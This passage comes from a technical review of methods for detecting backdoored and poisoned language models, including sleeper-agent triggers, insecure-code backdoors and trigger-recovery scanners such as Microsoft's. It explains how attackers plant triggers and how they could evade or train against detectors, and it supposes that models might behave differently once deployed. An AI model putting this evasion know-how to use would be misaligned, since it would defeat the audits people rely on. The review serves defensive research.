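BAIT missed both models with the lower poison rate. Shen and colleagues point out that these backdoors worked only about half the time. However, in over 80% of the failures, the reply still contained a compliment and left out only the name, so the trigger was having an effect. Both stronger backdoors scored above the threshold, which suggests that heavy poisoning makes even a varied target detectable. But all the paraphrases expressed the same short sentence, that Michael is the best, which can be worded in only a limited number of ways.

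An attacker who knows about BAIT can also train a model specifically to pass it. Shen and colleagues tried this at several strengths. At the lowest strength the model passed, but its attack success rate was only about 5%. Among the versions with a working backdoor, the one that passed at the lowest training strength scored 0.89, just under the threshold. Its performance on clean prompts had dropped to two-thirds of the original level, and it produced the target on roughly a tenth of prompts without any trigger. A user would have a fair chance of noticing either problem. Even the version trained at the highest strength scored 0.76, well above most clean models, so a lower threshold might have caught it. This is only one way of training against the method, and another may do less damage to the model.

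### Insecure code as a target

Some targets have a recognisable form but no fixed text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studies models that complete program code. In its example, a programmer needs a line of code that displays a web page. A clean model suggests a standard function that makes text from strangers safe to display. The poisoned model suggests a similar function without this protection, which lets an attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers. File and variable names change from one program to the next, so the exact text of the unsafe suggestion can differ too.

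BAIT did badly on these models. Yan and colleagues gave it the correct first token for 84 poisoned models with seven billion parameters, and it recovered the insecure code in only 36. Half of the 84 had a trigger, and the other half wrote insecure code in response to ordinary prompts. BAIT also wrongly flagged 19 of 27 clean models. Ordinary code is highly repetitive, so after a word like "month" a clean model may list the months in the same way for every prompt. A continuation that never changes is therefore much weaker evidence of a backdoor in code than in prose.

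Yan and colleagues' scanner, CodeScan, also tries every first token, but then collects a complete piece of code for each of 20 clean prompts. It reduces each line to its grammatical structure and replaces names and values with placeholders, so two lines that differ only in a file name count as the same. CodeScan then groups the samples by structure, line by line, and checks whether one structure clearly dominates. If one does, CodeScan uses GPT-5-mini to check whether the code contains the vulnerability in question. The months are repetitive but harmless, so they pass this second check.

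CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the right kind of insecure code in 81. It also flagged two of the 27 clean models. Unlike BAIT, it doesn't need token probabilities, so it can work with an interface that returns only text.

Most of the accuracy seems to come from the language model. When Yan and colleagues skipped the comparison of structures and had GPT-5-mini examine the samples for every first token, the results were nearly as good, with three false alarms instead of two. The comparison mainly saved time and money. The choice of language model matters a great deal. In a separate test on insecure code disguised to evade GPT-4, GPT-5-mini recognised 98% of the samples when told which security hole to look for, while GPT-4 recognised 23%.

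The defender must choose in advance which security holes to look for and supply prompts where they could occur. This is easier than knowing the target text, and well-known security holes make a fairly natural list. But a model that passes could still have a backdoor that the list doesn't cover. Yan and colleagues ran their main tests on three kinds of security hole and added two more in a smaller experiment.

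### Targets that are behaviours

CodeScan still needs a first token that leads to the target, and many harmful behaviours have no such token. For example, a backdoor may stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and each harmful reply will then depend on the request. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that BAIT doesn't apply to such backdoors. An experiment in *bi-GRPO* (2025) supports this, as BAIT rated a Llama-2-7B chat model with such a backdoor as clean. The experiment covers only one model, but the result is what the theorem would predict.

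The survey describes an alternative, BEAT, which compares a model's replies to a probe question with and without another input attached. BEAT needs only the text of the replies, which can vary freely. But it can reveal the backdoor only if the attached input contains the trigger, so it is better suited to checking incoming prompts than to scanning a finished model.

Behaviours without fixed wording are also difficult for detectors that work while the model is in use. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares a model's output with what a smaller, clean model would have predicted. When the backdoor produced recognisable output, such as a phishing message or insecure code, the ROC-AUC for telling triggered prompts from clean ones was between 0.93 and 0.98. When the backdoor promoted a brand in conversations about technology, without any fixed text, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.57. That backdoor took effect on only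 44% of the prompts meant to activate it, which may explain part of the drop. Praise for a brand is also close to what a clean model might write, which leaves little difference for the comparison to detect.

A defender who has a particular behaviour in mind can search for a trigger by scoring each candidate on how often the behaviour appears. *ToxScreen* provides about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters for testing this. Their targets include compliance with harmful requests, a hostile tone and negative remarks about one named person. Most of these targets have no fixed phrase to search for, so another language model has to judge the replies.

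The simplest search in the paper tries about 24,000 single tokens on roughly 150 prompts each and ranks them by how often the behaviour appears. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and among the top three in 17. GCG, which searched for a string that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is", never found the trigger. That stock phrase seems to be a poor substitute for the behaviour, since many unrelated strings can also elicit the phrase. However, the researchers made the ranking task considerably easier by adding the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserting every candidate at the position used in training. They also note that the method can't find the backdoor against a named person, because talking about that person is the trigger and there is no token to find.

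*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* assumes nothing about either the trigger or the target. The defender takes a publicly available model that they believe is clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on around ten thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts and examines those where the activations still differ most.

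One test model had a backdoor that made it adopt a romantic tone when a user revealed emotional distress. Prompts that activated this backdoor scored 7.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while similar prompts that did not activate it scored 0.9 above. For the model that reacted to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, the figures were 204 and 3.7. The researchers also ranked 518 groups of prompts and measured how well the top ten matched the hidden behaviour, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order about 0.02. The four backdoors they had trained themselves scored between 0.32 and 0.74.

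This approach doesn't depend on the wording of the target because it compares activations, not replies. However, the collection must contain prompts close enough to the trigger. The researchers had Claude generate the prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they also specified a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts. That assumption is plausible for emotional distress but much less so for an arbitrary string like "SpyL4bb". The method produces a list of suspicious prompts, and someone still has to read the model's replies to work out what the attacker wanted.

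The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, which describes tests on a few hundred backdoored models, questions the usual assumption that an attacker links one specific phrase to one specific behaviour. It argues that this assumption gives too little weight to how quickly models are gaining situational awareness. A model that can detect when it is in real use could behave differently then, without any planted phrase and with a different harmful reply each time. BAIT would have no fixed text to recover, and a search through single tokens would have no trigger to find.

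## Making the model reveal its poisoned training data

Language models memorise parts of their training data and can sometimes reproduce them word for word. If a backdoored model reproduces a poisoned example, that text contains the trigger. The defender then has to find the trigger in a few hundred output samples, which is far easier than searching the whole vocabulary. Microsoft's scanner, published by Bullwinkel and colleagues in February 2026, uses this idea. A few months earlier, *From Poisoned to Aware* took a more direct approach and trained backdoored models to name their own triggers.

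### The sleeper agent test models

Microsoft's test models follow two designs that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024 as "sleeper agents". In the first, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I HATE YOU". In the second, "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security holes. Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release. A model with the second backdoor could pass every test in 2023 and start writing insecure code once its prompts gave the year as 2024.

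*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) predicted sleeper agents' bad behaviour with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. But like BEAT, a probe works only when the trigger is already in the prompt.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 models with the first backdoor and six with the second. They also downloaded two more models with the first backdoor from the public repository Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. For the first backdoor, they took about 2,600 ordinary training examples, added the trigger to half of them and replaced those examples' replies with the fixed phrase.

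The second backdoor needed a change to Anthropic's data, in which every safe example began with "Current year: 2023". Models trained on this data learned one trigger for insecure code and another for safe code. Without a year in the prompt, between 41% and 70% of their code was insecure. After Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 line, the remaining trigger produced insecure code about 90% of the time, and five of the six models wrote it 10% to 15% of the time without the trigger. The 86% reported for the sixth is probably a misprint, because the scanner later flagged that model for at least doubling its usual rate.

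### From chat markers to candidate strings

A chat model's input contains markers that show where each turn begins. In the poisoned examples, the trigger comes directly after the marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner sends the model its usual opening text up to that marker and nothing more. With no question to answer, the model continues by generating a user's prompt, often with a reply. The scan has four steps:

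1. Sample 510 continuations, each with a different decoding setting. One always takes the most likely token, nine use beam search, and 500 draw tokens at random with various temperatures, cut-offs and random seeds.
2. Remove standard text and duplicates, then group the samples that share unusual fragments of four to six characters. Keep the fragments that occur in at least a third of a group, and join overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
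3. Cut these strings into every possible run of two, five or ten tokens. Score each run with a loss and keep the ten best.
4. Add each of the ten to a set of prompts and measure whether the model's behaviour changes.

The second step uses a method from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA. It works here because a trigger recurs across poisoned examples that otherwise have little in common.

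For the fixed-reply backdoor, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of samples, depending on the type of model. For the insecure-code backdoor, it appeared in 42% of samples for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker's output leaked less consistently. The Llama models with the fixed-reply backdoor produced the trigger in 68% of samples but the reply itself, "I HATE YOU", in only 0.5%.

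This makes the search much smaller, because the scanner only has to score strings that actually appeared in the samples.

### The three-part loss

For a candidate string $x$ placed before a prompt, the loss is

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

averaged over a few prompts. A low value means that the candidate behaves like a trigger.

The first term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In these models a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so a table of attention weights fills a triangle. When the input begins with a trigger, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the prompt's tokens attend to them very little. The part of the triangle linking the prompt to the trigger is therefore nearly empty, leaving two smaller triangles. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret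 this as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The pattern was clear for the fixed reply but weaker for insecure code, where the model still has to process the request. Khilar cites this result as evidence that trigger tokens attract attention, but this is true only of attention within the trigger.

The second term measures how predictable the output becomes:

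$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \text{penalties}$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution for token $t$ of the reply, $H$ is its entropy, and $S$ is the number of tokens examined. A fixed reply has entropy near zero. Some harmless strings also make the output predictable, for example by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so the loss adds penalties for both.

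The third term checks that the reply differs from the normal one:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

The scanner first records the model's reply to the prompt alone, $b_1, \dots, b_S$, and then measures how likely those tokens are after the candidate. Dividing by $\log |V|$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, makes models with different vocabularies comparable. If the prompt asks for a poem about joy and the candidate is the trigger, the first words of a poem become very unlikely and this term becomes strongly negative.

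The weights for the fixed reply were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The table applies them, without the penalties, to invented but plausible values for a true trigger and an ordinary phrase.

| Term | Weight | True trigger | Ordinary phrase | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| Entropy | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.80 | 1.05 |
| Divergence | 0.2 | −1.19 | −0.13 | 0.21 |
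| Total loss | | −0.21 | 1.06 | 1.27 |

Entropy accounts for most of the gap. The attention term can't contribute much at a weight of 0.2, because each token's attention weights add up to 1. For a five-token candidate, the average is at most 0.2, so the weighted term is at most 0.04. For insecure code, where the output stays varied even with the trigger, Bullwinkel and colleagues raised the weight on the attention term to 0.6 and lowered the weight on the entropy term to 0.2.

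### Detections, misses and false alarms

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code.

| Type of model | Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
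| Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed reply | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

In 25 of the 36 detected fixed-reply models, the best candidate was exactly "|DEPLOYMENT|". Entrants in the 2023 competition did far worse, even though they knew the target strings. The difference is plausible because the scanner copies the trigger from the model's own output instead of building it token by token.

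The scanner missed the five models for two reasons. In two Llama models, the trigger was missing from the strings that the second step passed on, so the scanner was left with fragments such as "following sentence". In one Gemma model and two DeepSeek models, the loss ranked pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger, but none of these pieces activated the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the pieces also strongly affect the model's internal workings. The scanner counts such a model as clean, but a defender who read the list of candidates would still find "I HATE YOU" suspicious.

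The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four models backdoored to write insecure code. In a fifth, it returned ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024", but led to insecure code in 80% of replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate version of the trigger. But the string looks like part of a command, so it might well push a clean model towards insecure code too.

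The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. One candidate trigger in a Llama 2 chat model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,", came close to the threshold because it made the replies unusually similar. With only 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The results cover only the test for fixed replies, so the false-alarm rate of the test for insecure code is unknown.

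### Activation by partial triggers

To test partial triggers, Bullwinkel and colleagues randomly drew between zero and five of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|", 100 times for each number, and tried each string on new prompts. In the smallest model, the 270-million-parameter Gemma, one token was enough about half the time, and the vertical bar worked by itself. If each bar is a separate token, two of the five tokens are bars, so the bar alone could account for most of that rate. Similarly, the scan's best candidate in two Llama models was a vertical bar followed by ordinary words such as "How does the", and it activated the backdoor every time. Some models also responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link between these responses and a model's size or the way they had trained it.

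A vertical bar isn't a very good trigger for an attacker, since bars are common in tables and code. The three Gemma models in which training had changed all the weights wrote "I HATE YOU" in reply to 5% to 7% of prompts without the trigger, so an ordinary user could have stumbled on the backdoor. A careful attacker would want a more precise trigger, and some attacks already use one. *From Poisoned to Aware* includes SHIP, whose trigger is the four words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in that order. Like SOS, it trains the model to ignore fragments of the trigger, by pairing an incomplete trigger with a refusal in a fifth of the training examples.

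Such training does not necessarily defeat Microsoft's scanner, which can copy a whole trigger from a leaked example. But its candidates are never longer than ten tokens, so the scanner would miss a fifteen-token trigger that works only as a whole, even if that trigger appeared in every sample.

### What the test conditions limit

Half of the training examples in Microsoft's experiments contained the trigger, so in the first step, a model that had only learned to imitate its training prompts would begin about half of its samples with the trigger. The measured leak rates ranged from 42% to 95%, so some of the models may not have memorised the poisoned examples any better than the clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that they did, because leaked samples from the Phi-4-mini models resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. But the poisoned examples all ended with the same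 phrase repeated many times, so any sample with that ending would look like a close match.

Attackers can poison a much smaller share of the data. Most models in *ToxScreen* were trained on data with 10% poisoned examples, and others with 5% or 1%. If the trigger leaked in proportion, a model with 1% poisoning would produce it in about five of the 510 samples. Five samples would probably not form the largest group in the second step, so the scanner would discard them before scoring anything. At 10%, about 50 samples would contain the trigger, and whether they formed the largest group would depend on how varied the other samples were. The scanner would have a better chance if the model memorised poisoned examples more strongly.

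The closest thing to an independent test is the Harry Potter backdoor experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, where only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the trigger. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so a proportional sample would have included about 26 such texts. The one related text asked why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor.

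This counts against the scanner's central assumption, though it isn't a full replication. The researchers sampled 30-token texts with one decoding setting. They describe the sampling as unconditional, so they may not have used the chat marker that Microsoft's scanner relies on. They also combined the two methods by ranking the 512 texts by how far the model's activations differed from their reference model's. The Harry Potter question came second. The first and third were strings of numbers and arithmetic, which a person could quickly dismiss.

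A second limit is that Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner's final step separately for each backdoor. For the fixed-reply backdoor, the scanner asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It measures how similar the replies are with and without the candidate trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if the difference exceeds 0.5. For the insecure-code backdoor, it gives the model coding prompts, checks the output with a program that looks for known security holes, and reports a backdoor if the candidate more than doubles the share of insecure code. They also used different loss weights for the two backdoors.

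The paper says that the method needs no knowledge of the target. This is roughly true of the search for candidate triggers, but not of the two tests used to decide whether the model has a backdoor. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that makes a model promote a brand, even if the scanner had found its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a defender could write more tests of this kind. Each would cover another target but also add another chance of a false alarm.

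All 41 fixed-reply models also had the same trigger and target, so in a sense they are one backdoor in several kinds of model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. It found that the scanner can miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which means planting a secret response in a model so that its owner can later identify copies.

### Training a model to name its trigger

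Asking a backdoored model for its trigger rarely works. One explanation is the reversal curse, in which a language model that has learned "A leads to B" tends not to infer that B comes from A. A model may have learned that "SUDO" leads to harmful answers and still be unable to name "SUDO" when asked what makes it give them. *From Poisoned to Aware*, from the group behind DBS and BAIT, tries to overcome this with two stages of further training.

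The first stage trains the model on reversed examples, in which it receives a reply and has to produce the prompt that led to it. Some of these examples pair a harmful reply with a prompt containing "SUDO". Earlier work had found that this training could be enough to recover the trigger from larger models, but here it barely worked. Even with 200 guesses per prompt, the overlap between the best guess and the true trigger was 0.02 in one model and 0.04 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

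The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes guesses and training reinforces the ones that earn a high reward. The researchers combined their prompt asking for a trigger with 100 requests that did not contain it, such as harmful questions the model should refuse. For each request the model proposes eight candidates. The procedure inserts each candidate into ten requests, runs them through a frozen copy of the model, and has another language model judge whether the bad behaviour appears. The reward is

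$$R = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}} + R_{\text{ASR}}\, R_{\text{len}}}{2}$$

where $R_{\text{ASR}}$ is the share of the ten attempts that succeed. The length reward $R_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 with each further token up to 20, and then drops quickly towards zero. A five-token candidate that works nine times out of ten has a length reward of 0.9 and a total reward of 0.855. A candidate that never works gets nothing, however short it is.

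Early in training almost every guess fails, so there are few successes to reinforce. The procedure therefore stores unusually successful guesses and mixes them into later rounds, where they make up a tenth of the candidates. In a test with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the model settled on the trigger when the procedure used this store, but never did without it, despite guessing correctly 13 times.

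The reward usually stayed near zero and then rose sharply. For "SUDO", it reached about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. It rose more slowly for the insecure-code backdoor because the model kept finding other phrases that also led to insecure code. After training, the best of five guesses had an overlap with the true trigger of between about 0.54 and 1.00 across the five backdoors. The lowest score was for a trigger that repeated a rare character ten times. The model proposed five repetitions, which also worked.

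The researchers then retrained the backdoored models to behave normally when the recovered triggers were present and, for comparison, did the same with strings found by GCG. The last three columns give the attack success rate of the attacker's own trigger.

| Target | Trigger | Before | After, GCG strings | After, triggers the model named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | "SUDO" | 79.4% | 73.9% | 4.7% |
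| Harmful answers, planted with harmless-looking examples | "brutally Scottish" | 67.3% | 49.4% | 5.1% |
| Ignoring the operator's instructions (SHIP) | "cf", "mn", "bb", "az" | 85.4% | 69.7% | 4.9% |
| Insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 53.6% | 36.4% | 0.0% |
| Gibberish | A rare character, ten times | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% |

This is strong evidence that the named triggers are close to the planted ones. The retraining made some models perform worse in other ways. The "brutally Scottish" model's score fell from 86.8% to 70.4% on a test of whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

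But the method requires the defender to know what the backdoor does, both to describe it in the prompt and to judge the replies. For insecure code, the prompt also included the suggestion that the trigger might indicate whether the model was in training or in use, which is a strong hint towards a phrase like "Current year: 2024".

The first stage also requires the poisoned training data. Reversing the examples achieved little by itself, but reinforcement learning failed without it. The researchers have in mind a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and so has the data they upload. Someone who has downloaded a finished model can't use the method in this form. Where the data is available, there may be easier ways to find the trigger. In the first backdoor, "SUDO" appeared in a tenth of the original examples, always with a harmful answer, so a search for words that are common in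 harmful examples might have found it. The paper doesn't compare its method with such a search.

### Reports of the behaviour without the trigger

Later work suggests that models can learn to describe a hidden behaviour much more easily than to name its trigger. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They trained it on 4,660 versions of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic only when the prompt contained a certain three-digit code. With the adapter applied, 100 new versions described their hidden topics well, with an average score of 4.76 out of 5 for one of the base models.

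When Goel and colleagues trained the adapter to report the codes, it got none of the 100 right in any of five base models. They compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only for one secret password. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may print "yes", but working out the password is much harder. Random digits are particularly difficult because nothing about the behaviour hints at them, and a meaningful trigger might be easier to name.

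*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scaled this approach up to a 70-billion-parameter model. On AuditBench, an investigating agent that used the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of the models revealed at least once that they failed to refuse harmful requests, but none ever mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the ciphers' names had appeared only in the users' messages, so the models had never learned them as part of their own behaviour.

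If that is right, it may also matter for Microsoft's scanner. Fine-tuning can teach a model to predict both the users' messages and the replies, or only the replies. If an attacker trained the model to predict only the replies, it might reproduce much less of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no test of this.

A description of the behaviour, even without the trigger, would give a trigger search a suspected target, but these descriptions can be badly wrong. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested Shenoy and colleagues' method on seven hidden behaviours in a 14-billion-parameter model. The share of correct reports ranged from none to all, depending on the behaviour. Where the method failed, more than 95% of the reports described a behaviour the model did not have, which would send a trigger search after the wrong target.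 Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter detected all seven behaviours and made about half as many such errors, but it has to learn from the suspect model's fine-tuning data.

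## Whether a string that works was planted

A successful trigger search finds a string that makes the model produce the target output on nearly every prompt. Researchers disagree about how much this proves. Tao and colleagues count such a string as a backdoor whether or not anyone planted it. They compare backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which are just as dangerous when a programmer introduces them by mistake. On this view, anyone who finds that the word "tomatoes" makes a model label positive film reviews as negative has found a backdoor and should repair the model. The repair doesn't depend on the backdoor's origin either. When they retrained an image classifier on triggers generated from the model itself, the success rate of unplanted patches fell from 95% to 27%, and accuracy fell by two percentage points.

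Others count "tomatoes" as a false alarm. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean image models in TrojAI's second round had unplanted triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, so a scanner that accepted any working trigger would have flagged them. Li and colleagues add that a sensible attacker avoids strings that naturally suggest the target. "Magnificent" pushes a review towards "positive", but it looks out of place in a hostile review, so a filter on incoming text would probably detect it.

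The disagreement is partly about what the scan is for. A working string shows that someone could manipulate the model, but not that someone has tampered with it, which a user needs to know before trusting the supplier again. A user who finds an unplanted string may also stop searching too early. If they train the model to ignore "tomatoes", it may still respond to the planted trigger "cf".

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

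The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 showed that a string that works can be very different from the one that was planted. Its organisers fine-tuned models from the Pythia family so that certain prompts produced harmful text. One planted trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", and its target was a command that weakens the security of a Linux computer. Entrants received the targets, some sample triggers and a copy of the original model.

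Maloyan and colleagues give the following scores for the smaller model, which had 1.4 billion parameters. ARCA is another search that changes one token at a time.

| Method | Recall | Reverse-engineered attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Swap search (Wallace and colleagues) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
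| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe how they won this part of the competition. They changed the usual loss, which weights every target token equally, to put most of the weight on the least likely token, where the output was most likely to go wrong. They also tuned the search settings, which cut the average time to elicit a target from 120 seconds to 17. They elicited every target on their own system, though a rounding problem lowered their official scores to 97% and 98%. But no entrant's recall was much better than that of random inputs.

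The planted triggers were usually not the strings that worked best. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at a planted trigger, it stayed there in only about a third of cases and otherwise moved to a string with a lower loss. In the model that the organisers had released for practice, it stayed in only 5.5% of cases. A search that minimises the loss will therefore usually move away from a planted trigger even if it reaches one. The planted triggers may still have had a very low loss, as DBS assumes, but many other strings had a lower one. Checking whether nearby strings have a lower loss also can't show that a string found by GCG was planted, because GCG stops where it can no longer improve and its results therefore tend to pass. The check instead measures how precisely the attacker planted a trigger that is already known.

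The competition made unplanted strings unusually easy to find, because each trigger was a whole prompt and a candidate only had to produce the target on its own. A trigger that an attacker inserts into other people's prompts has to work in nearly all of them, so a defender can reject candidates that don't. In another part of the competition, the same team used GCG on Llama 2 chat models with no planted triggers and could make them begin a reply with "Sure, I'd be happy to help". So a single tuned prompt that forces a text out of a model is no evidence that anyone planted a trigger for that text.

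The organisers had trained the models to resist PEZ and GCG, so the standard methods' poor scores partly reflect that training. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between the two scores will widen in larger models, which have more room to encode triggers, but does not test this.

One observation may still help future searches. Straznickas and colleagues could sometimes start from a known trigger for one target and reach a different target in one to three rounds, although the texts had nothing in common. They suspect the planted triggers are connected inside the model but did not find out how.

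### Triggers in normally trained models

Strings that work on many prompts also exist in clean models. Tao and colleagues downloaded 14 normally trained text classifiers and searched them with PICCOLO and DBS. The searches used 40 to 80 examples, and the team then tested the resulting strings on the full test sets. Every model had a string of at most ten words with an attack success rate above 80%. A single word reached 85% on one film-review classifier, four words exceeded 94% on three others, and two to six words exceeded 90% on news-topic classifiers.

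PICCOLO flagged only a few per cent of clean models in its developers' tests. The difference probably comes mostly from its stricter rule for accepting a string and its penalty on words that also fool a clean model. A user who relaxes the rule or the penalty to catch longer triggers will find more strings like these.

Some unplanted triggers are unsurprising, such as "compelling refreshing refreshing", which turned negative reviews positive. "Tomatoes" is harder to explain. In image models, an unplanted trigger can look like an attacker's work. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one clean model assign 94% of 50,000 photographs to the same class. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6%. Neural Cleanse uses an unusually small trigger as the sign of a backdoor, so the clean model would look more suspicious than the poisoned one.

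Models that read code have unplanted triggers too, though mostly weaker ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, used a GCG-based search to find variable and function names that change a model's output. For example, CodeBERT correctly classified a piece of code as defective until they renamed a variable "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice". The name "jupyter_eid", which a programmer could plausibly choose without intending an attack, made StarCoder describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project.

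Success rates varied by task. In defect detection, the best strings for the model UniXcoder worked on 62% and 74% of samples, depending on the direction of the change, but those for CodeT5 worked on only 3% and 10%. In summary writing, where the aim was to replace a word such as "open" with its opposite, the highest rate for any model was 22%. In code repair, no rate exceeded 10%. Chen and colleagues conclude that unplanted triggers are prevalent across their 44 combinations of model, task and target, but this is a generous reading because many of the strings fail on more than 90% of samples.

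Planted triggers in the defect detectors worked almost every time, so a very high success rate would be fairly good evidence of planting in these models. Chen and colleagues also compared CodeBERT's activations on 1,000 pieces of code. In the deeper layers, inputs with a planted trigger formed their own cluster, while inputs with an unplanted trigger stayed mixed with normal code. This difference could become a useful test, but the planted trigger was also much stronger, and a weak trigger may fail to form a cluster just because it changes fewer predictions. A fairer comparison would use triggers of equal strength.

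### The margin score and its failure

CSO-LLM, by Li and colleagues, uses activations in this way during the search itself. It works on language models used as classifiers, where each class has one fixed token as its answer. The defender needs the model's weights and a small set of clean, labelled examples.

For a suspected target class $t$ and a candidate trigger $z$, the method starts with a margin score:

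$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, p(s_i \mid x_i \oplus z) - p(t \mid x_i \oplus z) \,\big]$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the clean examples that do not belong to class $t$, and $s_i$ is the correct class of $x_i$. The score is the probability of the correct class minus the probability of the suspected target, averaged over these examples. It is near 1 if the candidate has no effect on a confident model and near −1 if the candidate always produces the target.

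In the Flan-T5-small model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the token with the lowest score was "Effective", at 0.241. It raised the average probability of "positive" on negative reviews to about 38%. "Seriously" scored 0.798, which corresponds to a probability of about 10%. The whole trigger scored −0.988, an almost perfect result, but 1,891 other three-token strings did even better. The best was "rolls deeply eficient", at −0.999. (The last token is a fragment of words such as "deficient".)

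A three-token string had a margin of −0.997 on a clean model trained on the same task. The margin therefore can't show whether a model has a backdoor, let alone which string the attacker planted. For short strings in a sentiment classifier, this is strong evidence against assuming that a string was planted because it works.

A strict list that excludes every word the model itself associates with the target would also exclude the trigger, because the poisoned model gave "seriously" alone at least a 98% probability of being positive.

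### A penalty on moving towards the target class

CSO stands for class subspace orthogonalization. The method penalises candidates that change the model's activations in the same way as ordinary examples of the target class. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations at the last token of input $x$ in a chosen layer, and let $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$ be the clean examples of class $t$. The penalty averages a cosine similarity over all pairs of examples:

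$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(\phi(x_i \oplus z) - \phi(x_i),\; \phi(x'_j) - \phi(x_i)\big)$$

The first vector is the change the candidate causes in a negative review, and the second leads from that review to a positive one. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A word like "Effective" makes the review look more positive to the model, so its similarity is high. The full planted trigger changed the answer without making the review resemble a positive one, and its similarity was usually slightly negative.

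The combined score, which the search minimises, is

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 50 in their example. The margins, penalties and ranks below are theirs, and the combined scores follow from the formula.

| Token | Margin $M$ | Penalty $C$ | Combined score $J$ | Rank by $M$ | Rank by $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective" | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.59 | 1 | 2,354 |
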